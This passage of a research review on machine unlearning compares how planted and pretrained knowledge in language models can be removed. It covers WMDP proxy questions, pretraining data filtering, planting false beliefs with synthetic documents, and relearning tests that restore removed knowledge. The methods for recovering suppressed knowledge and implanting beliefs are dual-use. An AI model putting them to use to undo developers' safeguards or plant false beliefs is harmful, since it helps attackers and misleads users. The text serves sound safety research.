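These curves track only the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. A slower decline might mean that real knowledge is harder to remove, or that it needs a higher learning rate. In Chew and colleagues' own results, RMU clearly beat a method called KL Min at a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. A fairer comparison would adjust the settings for each kind of knowledge and measure how much other knowledge the model had lost by the time it forgot a given amount of the target knowledge.

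They offer a mathematical argument about that loss. Let γ be the amount by which removal must lower the model's score on the target knowledge. For pretraining knowledge, they prove that the score on other knowledge must fall by at least

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

Here K limits how quickly the target score can change as the weights move, μ sets how quickly other knowledge deteriorates, and ε₀ limits how quickly that knowledge could improve at first. Under the conditions of the proof, this amount is above zero. For fine-tuned knowledge, the loss of other knowledge can be zero, because restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes the target.

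The proof's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions, so it explains little. The proof assumes that moving the weights away from the pretrained model harms other knowledge, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. It also measures loss against the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't count anything useful the model learned during fine-tuning.

Kawakami and colleagues found a larger difference between planted and pretrained knowledge, though they matched the two less carefully. They taught LLaVA-1.5-13B about 100 fictional people and removed 50 of them. They also picked 45 real celebrities whom the model already knew well and removed 20. Each person had ten questions, half of them with a photograph. Gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO all lowered accuracy on the targets in both cases. Removing the fictional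 people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a test of general visual ability, by at most about 10 per cent, while removing the celebrities lowered it by over 90 per cent.

The choice of which weights to update may explain some of this. Kawakami and colleagues say they used LoRA for the fictional people but don't say so for the celebrities. In another of their tests, gradient ascent lowered the MMBench score from 75.1 to 48.8 when it could change only the language model, and to 71.1 when it could also change the matrix connecting the image encoder to the language model.

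Neither result carries over directly to text, because an image-and-text model can lose the link between a face and a name while keeping its other knowledge of the person. After Chew and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3-VL-8B, its accuracy fell from 89 to 2 per cent on multiple-choice questions with pictures, but only from 86 to 84 per cent on questions that gave the name in text.

Text-only evidence points in the same direction, but the comparison is even less well matched. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on both TOFU and RWKU, which covers famous people. After NPO, word overlap on the answers about ten TOFU authors fell from 0.73 to 0.26. On the answers about famous people, it rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.87. The TOFU models were versions of Llama-2, the RWKU models were versions of Llama-3, and the settings differed.

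### Possible explanations

Roger's preferred explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. In a later reply, Roger said the evidence for this had grown and that even unrelated fine-tuning could probably remove the birthdays. If so, some of the apparent success of removal methods on fine-tuned facts is ordinary forgetting, which would be visible in a continued-training control.

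Planted facts may also have too few connections to other knowledge. A commenter on Roger's post suggested that a model has to memorise random birthdays one by one, which could make them easier to remove completely, so that retraining on other birthdays would not bring them back. Roger answered that the exact years of historical events are also fairly isolated, yet they came back about as readily as facts from academic subjects. If isolation explained the difference, recovery of the years should have fallen between that of birthdays and academic facts. His reply is reasonable but not decisive, because training text mentions a famous war in far more contexts than an invented person's birthday.

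Connections don't protect a fact from every removal method. The reversal that Shah and colleagues found for entangled facts depended on the method used. After training on text with substituted names and terms, more entangled facts were still remembered better (correlations of 0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting, they were remembered slightly less well (correlations of −0.14 to −0.25).

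Recency could be a third cause, since a model learns fine-tuned facts last. But in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the latest material was usually the slowest to remove. Those experiments reordered fine-tuning stages, so it's unclear whether the same holds between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Finally, an experimenter who plants facts has the exact text that the model trained on, whereas someone removing real knowledge usually has to write or collect a substitute. Exact wording seems to matter little. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that models treated with a partly masked, rewritten or watermarked forget set made over 93 per cent of the same errors as models treated with the original. That result doesn't cover a forget set that is missing half the documents, which is the more likely problem with real knowledge.

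The case for superficial fine-tuning therefore looks strongest, though much of the evidence comes from LoRA.

### How deeply a model holds a planted fact

Fine-tuned facts are not always superficial in their effects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models treat planted false claims like genuine knowledge. They planted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using three methods:

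- A system prompt, a standing instruction shown to the model before each conversation, presented the claim as true. Another model wrote 20 versions, and the researchers used the most convincing.
- AlphaEdit changed chosen weights to link the subject to the false answer.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents consistent with the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

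One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely the models applied this claim, Slocum and colleagues asked them to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. Models given the prompt or trained on the documents generally used the false temperature. AlphaEdit rarely produced such consistent effects.

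They then challenged the claims in three ways. They told the models that recent fine-tuning had taught them something false and asked them to answer from first principles, had them look for errors in a text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claims. Models trained on documents mostly kept them, except for the most absurd ones. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, having the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

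The results can depend on the question format, though. A model trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A removal test that used only one of these formats could lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the claim was present before removal.

### What truth probes find

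Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes, which are linear classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They trained one on 200 ordinary questions and applied it to the planted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims.

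In a harder test, the probe could learn what planted falsehoods look like. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The table shows the results after document training.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the probe detect it? |
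|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None detected |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Two of five detected |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Detected |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected |

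The probe may have detected some claims because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, so detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. Still, a linear probe found no difference for the most plausible claims, even though the model had learned them in fine-tuning.

### Choosing plausible facts

These results favour planting plausible facts for learning about ordinary knowledge. An absurd claim may be easy to single out for removal because the model represents it differently, and it may also fade unusually slowly, as the claim about mammals from Uranus did. But nobody has tested whether plausible planted facts are harder to remove, and Slocum and colleagues didn't try to remove anything.

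Plausible facts bring back the problem of guessing. Even before training, the original model often agreed with the false claims about events after its training data ended. Choosing details with many equally plausible values solves this. Dora Sloan's random birthday, 15 May 1968, is a good example because it doesn't conflict with anything a model knows. No earlier training text contradicts her biography, just as none contradicts the event claims that the probe missed.

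Experimenters can estimate in advance how difficult it will be to plant a claim that contradicts real facts. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question. That probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was much less useful.

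### Making planted facts more like ordinary knowledge

Varying the documents has the best evidence behind it. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. More variety made little difference to performance on direct questions about the claim but greatly improved performance on questions about its consequences. An experimenter who tests only direct recall therefore wouldn't notice that a model trained on repetitive documents does poorly on questions about the fact's consequences. Consistency between the documents also helped. Whether they cited real institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference.

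Mixing in ordinary text makes the training less narrow. Models trained only on synthetic documents sometimes brought up the planted claim when asked barely related questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that such training also leaves traces of its subject in a model's activations on unrelated text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten synthetic ones reduced these traces considerably, though in one small Qwen model they never disappeared. A removal method might exploit such traces, which a fact scattered through pretraining would probably not leave.

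Slocum and colleagues reduced unwanted mentions further by starting every synthetic document with a special tag and not training the model to predict the tag. This taught the model to bring up the claim mainly when it saw the tag. This method suits their purpose, but a removal experiment should avoid it, because ordinary knowledge doesn't depend on a tag and the planted fact would be partly hidden before removal began.

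The wording of the planted documents needs checking too. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the planted claim. Comparing how often words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" appear in those documents and in web text would catch this problem before training.

Some planted facts should also be connected to one another. Wu and colleagues found that facts from the same passage were hard to remove separately, and real documents contain many such passages. But the recovery test that retrains the model on some facts and asks about others needs independent facts. An experiment could include both kinds, using the random birthdays for the recovery test and the connected facts to measure how much removing one fact damages its neighbours.

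Training all the weights instead of an adapter is another sensible change, given the contrast in Borisiuk and colleagues' results. Unlike pretraining, an adapter limits where a fact can go. Slocum and colleagues planted claims even with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, when they trained it for ten passes instead of one.

Inserting the facts during pretraining would remove the difference in timing, and the Hubble models could be used to measure how much that difference matters. An experimenter could take the standard model, which never saw the biographies, and fine-tune all its weights on them until it recalled them in new wording as well as the perturbed model, which learned them in pretraining. The next step would be to remove the same half of the biographies from each model, at several strengths, and compare how much of the other half survived at equal levels of forgetting. If the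 biographies learned in pretraining proved much harder to remove, Roger's guess would be right. If the two models behaved alike, the next comparison would be with real people whom the training data mentions about as often as the invented ones.

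## Using harmless stand-ins to draw conclusions about hazardous knowledge

Much of the interest in knowledge removal concerns knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers can't study that knowledge by planting it. A planting experiment is useful to others only if they can read the exact text, download the exposed model and repeat the recovery tests. If the facts were hazardous, the text would help an attacker, the exposed model would give the same help to anyone who asked, and the recovery tests would show how to undo a developer's safeguards.

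Researchers use harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge. Some choose real knowledge that is closely related to the hazard but that experts consider safe to publish. Others choose an ordinary science, such as medicine or the general biology that Shilov and colleagues removed from their masked models.

### Screened questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cyber security and 408 on chemistry. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, but not the hazardous knowledge itself. Specialists flagged any question they considered sensitive, and two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question. The team also had the benchmark assessed against United States export controls.

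WMDP is still the usual test. *Mark, Don't Erase*, a 2026 paper on dual-use knowledge, uses it for all evaluations in hazardous subjects and mentions the screening. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tests a new removal method on WMDP's biology and cyber-security questions.

Models learn both the proxy knowledge and the hazardous knowledge it stands in for during ordinary pretraining, from overlapping literature with the same technical vocabulary. But the screening removed the most dangerous details from the proxy, and multiple-choice questions can't measure whether a model could guide someone through a long task.

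Li and colleagues introduced RMU in the same paper. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by only one point, but accuracy on ordinary virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent.

They also tested whether the proxy predicts results on more hazardous knowledge. The screening had removed 122 biology questions, which they kept private. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the published questions, before and after RMU. This is the paper's most direct evidence for transfer, but it covers one model and one method, and with 122 questions, each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

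The fall in virology scores suggests that RMU disrupts how a model processes a whole subject. This would explain the result, since it would lower scores on hazardous and harmless questions alike. A method that removed individual facts might erase the published answers and leave the private ones intact.

### Medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they couldn't afford to train models large enough for tests of dangerous capabilities to be informative. Like hazardous biology, medicine includes procedures as well as facts, has sources scattered across the web, and borders on a subject that the model should keep, in this case biology. However, medical advice is far more common online than detailed hazardous knowledge.

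The method filters tokens instead of whole documents. A news report about a war may contain two sentences about a disease, and deleting the report to remove them would also remove its coverage of the war. A small classifier marks the medical tokens. In one version of the method, the model still receives those tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

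The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In the largest, replacing the medical tokens was equivalent to cutting the compute used to learn medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology but showed no noticeable loss in subjects less related to medicine.

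Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as the one treated with RMU, while the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) slowed relearning further by mixing gradient ascent steps on medical text into pretraining on filtered data. Their model with 1 billion weights needed over 20 times as many tokens to catch up as one trained with filtering alone.

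### Pretraining with and without the proxy text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) came close to a planting experiment on a hazardous subject. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats, and later trained them on up to 305 million tokens of such text. They could therefore measure what each model lacked at the start, and they knew exactly which text it was trained on afterwards.

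They built the filter in three steps:

1. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained.
2. A program searched the training data for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed.
3. A small classifier read the others and decided which to remove.

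The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the term search flagged. The weak filter did the same in the main pretraining stage, but used the classifier in the final stage, which covered 50 billion tokens and contained more scientific text. The filtered models trained on some documents more than once so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation, even with the classifier in both stages.

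The deliberately broad term search caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. The share of flagged documents that are relevant must be lower on the web, because over a third of the test set was relevant text. The strong filter removed about 34 million pretraining documents, so the filtered model also lacks a good deal of ordinary science and is a less exact reference than a standard Hubble model.

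The filtered models' ignorance was hard to measure because many of WMDP's biology questions can be guessed. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent. Three other language models all guessed the right answer to 405 of the questions from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues scored those separately.

| Model | All questions | Guessable from the options | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
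| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the questions in the last column, the strongly filtered model kept (34.7 − 25) / (43.2 − 25), or about 53 per cent, of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. It scored around chance on another version of the test, which measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options. Some of the remaining advantage therefore probably comes from skill at multiple-choice tests, though the model may also have inferred some answers from ordinary biology.

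### Filtering compared with removal after training

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of the representation rerouting that Wei and colleagues tried on Hubble. O'Brien's team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training. This training disturbs the model's internal vectors during removal to draw out hidden knowledge, then trains the model to suppress it.

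Before any further training, circuit breaking and filtering did about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the options were hidden. Neither damaged general knowledge much.

After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, the circuit-breaking models quickly regained their proxy knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. The articles can't have taught the models the answers, so circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in the weights.

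The researchers then trained the models on WMDP's biology papers for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models that had existing methods applied after training. They did worse in one other test, in which an attacker altered the models' internal vectors before they answered multiple-choice questions.

Training on the papers taught the filtered models something new, but in the circuit-breaking models it could also uncover knowledge they already had. The filtered models therefore provide the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from relearning tests, which is how long a model takes to learn the material for the first time.

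O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, who could cheaply run a few thousand more. They think obtaining good training text may be harder, since WMDP's questions and papers cost over $200,000 to produce.

In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments measured answers to proxy questions.

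### False documents and open books

O'Brien and colleagues also tried planting false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the WMDP papers. One contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text radically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. They mixed these documents into the data for the final stage of pretraining.

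The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Training on the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the test, much as invented events seem to have done in the work of Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

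They also suggest that rewriting each paper separately failed to produce a coherent set of false beliefs. This is consistent with Slocum and colleagues, who succeeded with thousands of documents that all supported the same claim. Experiments that plant false science as a stand-in should therefore include a control model trained on equally technical documents about something else.

Another experiment tested whether the filtered models could use information in the prompt that they hadn't learned in training. The researchers generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented them from using it, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

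Filtering removes what a model can recall but leaves its ability to read a paper and apply it. This remaining ability may matter little when a person could find and understand the paper unaided, but it matters more if the model can explain a paper that the person couldn't follow.

### Reasons to doubt transfer

Hazardous knowledge differs from planted facts in ways that could change which removal methods work.

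A model can work out some hazardous knowledge from ordinary science. Experiments with random details, such as Dora Sloan's birthday, don't test for this. A removal method could therefore match a model that never saw the planted facts and still leave part of the hazardous knowledge in place. This problem probably grows as models improve. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a filtered subject from a few missed examples or from material it finds with a search tool.

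Much hazardous knowledge is procedural. Li and colleagues include questions about troubleshooting experiments, because carrying out a procedure requires more than knowing isolated facts. This could make removal easier or harder. If a procedure has ten steps and a model recalls each with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, it gets all ten right 35 per cent of the time. Lowering the probability for each step to 50 per cent cuts that to 0.1 per cent. But the steps usually aren't independent, and a model may be able to infer missing steps from the procedure's purpose.

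The forget set is also likely to be incomplete. WMDP's forget set for biology is a collection of relevant papers, but the model may also have learned from lectures, news articles and forum posts. Li and colleagues suggest that this gap may partly explain why SCRUB performed poorly, since the method is known to struggle when most of the relevant training examples are missing. Filtering has the same weakness. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

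Finally, recall is only part of how much a model helps someone who means harm. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows. Materials and equipment may also limit an attacker more than knowledge does. Li and colleagues reply that this could change as laboratory work becomes easier to automate or outsource, and that some knowledge helps people get around such obstacles. Both points seem right, but we can't tell from them how much a lower score reduces the danger. Measuring an ability directly would help. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) does this for models of protein sequences by measuring the compute needed to restore a lost capability through fine-tuning.

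### Does failure count for more than success?

A common-sense reply is that planted facts are an easy test. If a method can't remove an invented birthday when the experimenter has the exact text, it is unlikely to remove a scattered body of expert knowledge. On this view, failure on planted facts is evidence against a method, but success is no evidence that the method would remove hazardous knowledge.

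If failing a planted-fact test makes a removal method less likely to work on hazardous knowledge, then passing must make it at least slightly more likely to work. Suppose that 20 of 100 methods work on hazardous knowledge and that all 20 pass the test. If 40 of the other 80 also pass, a method that passes has a 33 per cent chance of working, up from 20 per cent. If 72 of them pass, the chance is only 22 per cent. A pass is therefore stronger evidence when fewer ineffective methods pass. A test that tries to recover the planted fact with new phrasings, and compares the results with those of a model never exposed to it, should give better evidence than a test that checks only whether the planted answer has gone.

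Even success on a recovery test should be interpreted cautiously, because gradient difference did well on Random Birthdays but badly on pretraining knowledge, including WMDP questions.

Failure on planted facts also doesn't guarantee failure on hazardous knowledge, because planted facts aren't easier to remove in every way. A hazardous detail that appears on three web pages might be easier to remove than a Hubble biography repeated 256 times. The Hubble test also required methods to spare very similar biographies. A developer removing a hazardous subject might accept losing closely related knowledge, as happened with virology, so a method could fail on Hubble because it lacks precision that the developer doesn't need.

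If planted facts come back after brief retraining on other facts, that is strong evidence against using the removal method on an open model, which anyone can retrain. But a method that removes the planted facts and also damages other biographies might still be useful for removing a whole subject.

### A study that would measure transfer

Researchers could measure transfer by running the same removal methods on several stand-ins and checking whether the methods rank in the same order.

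| Stand-in | Can a model infer it? | Procedural? | Are all the sources known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious people | Hardly, if the details are random | No | Yes |
| Invented technical procedures | As much as the experimenter chooses | Yes | Yes |
| A harmless science | Partly | Partly | Nearly, after filtering |
| Screened proxy (WMDP biology) | Partly | Partly | Nearly, after filtering |

The invented procedures should be new, safe and possible to carry out. One could be a twelve-step method for folding and dyeing cloth to produce a particular pattern. The order of the folds and colours would be arbitrary, so a model couldn't guess it, but other steps would follow from ordinary knowledge of dyeing. Each document would describe only some of the steps. The questions would test whether the model could give the next step, the cause of a spoiled pattern or the whole sequence.

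Soil science would be a better choice of harmless science than medicine. It has laboratory methods and neighbouring subjects, but removing it wouldn't also remove much of what the proxy covers.

The experimenters would filter both real subjects out of the web text. They would then pretrain one model with all four kinds of material added at recorded steps, and four reference models that each lacked one kind. A run at the scale of Deep Ignorance takes about 15,600 GPU hours, so five would take about 78,000, well under half of what Hubble used. Smaller models would need less compute but might learn too little of the proxy to test. Inserting all four kinds during pretraining would avoid mixing up the type of knowledge with the stage at which the model learned it.

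They would apply ten removal methods to each kind of material, with the same effort spent on tuning each one. The strength of each method would be set by a common limit, such as a 5 per cent loss on neighbouring knowledge. The main score would be the recoverable share after retraining, and methods would rank from lowest to highest. If d is the difference between a method's ranks on two stand-ins and n is the number of methods, the rank correlation is

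ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

If the squared differences add up to 40 across ten methods, ρ is 1 − 240/990, or about 0.76. With ten methods, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

Variation between random seeds would lower the correlation even if transfer were perfect. Suppose repeating the experiment on one stand-in with new seeds gives a ranking that correlates at 0.8 with the original. Two stand-ins with that reliability would be expected to correlate at no more than about 0.8, so an observed value of 0.6 would indicate better transfer than it would if the maximum were 1.

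The pattern of correlations would show which objections matter. If the ranking for fictitious people matched the one for invented procedures but not those for the two real subjects, the procedural form would probably not be the cause of the mismatch. The experimenters could then leave half the documents about the dyeing procedures out of the forget set. If the ranking changed to match those for the real subjects, incomplete forget sets would be the likely cause. They could run the same kind of test by varying how many steps a model can infer.

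Studies that use stand-ins should report scores as well as ranks, because a method could come first on every stand-in and still leave most of the stand-in knowledge recoverable. The size of an advantage also may not carry over from one subject to another. Document filtering beat circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten in Deep Ignorance, but beat RMU on medicine by a factor of only 1.5. These comparisons used different methods and measures, so a common design is needed to tell how much of the difference comes from the subject.

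Two additions would make the study more informative about hazardous knowledge. First, whoever holds a private set of hazardous questions, such as the 122 that Li and colleagues withheld, could test the treated models and publish only the scores. Second, volunteers could try to dye the cloth with help from the exposed model, a treated model or the reference model. If a treated model failed the recall questions but its users still produced the pattern more often than the reference model's users, recall would be a poor measure of whether removal had made a model less useful.
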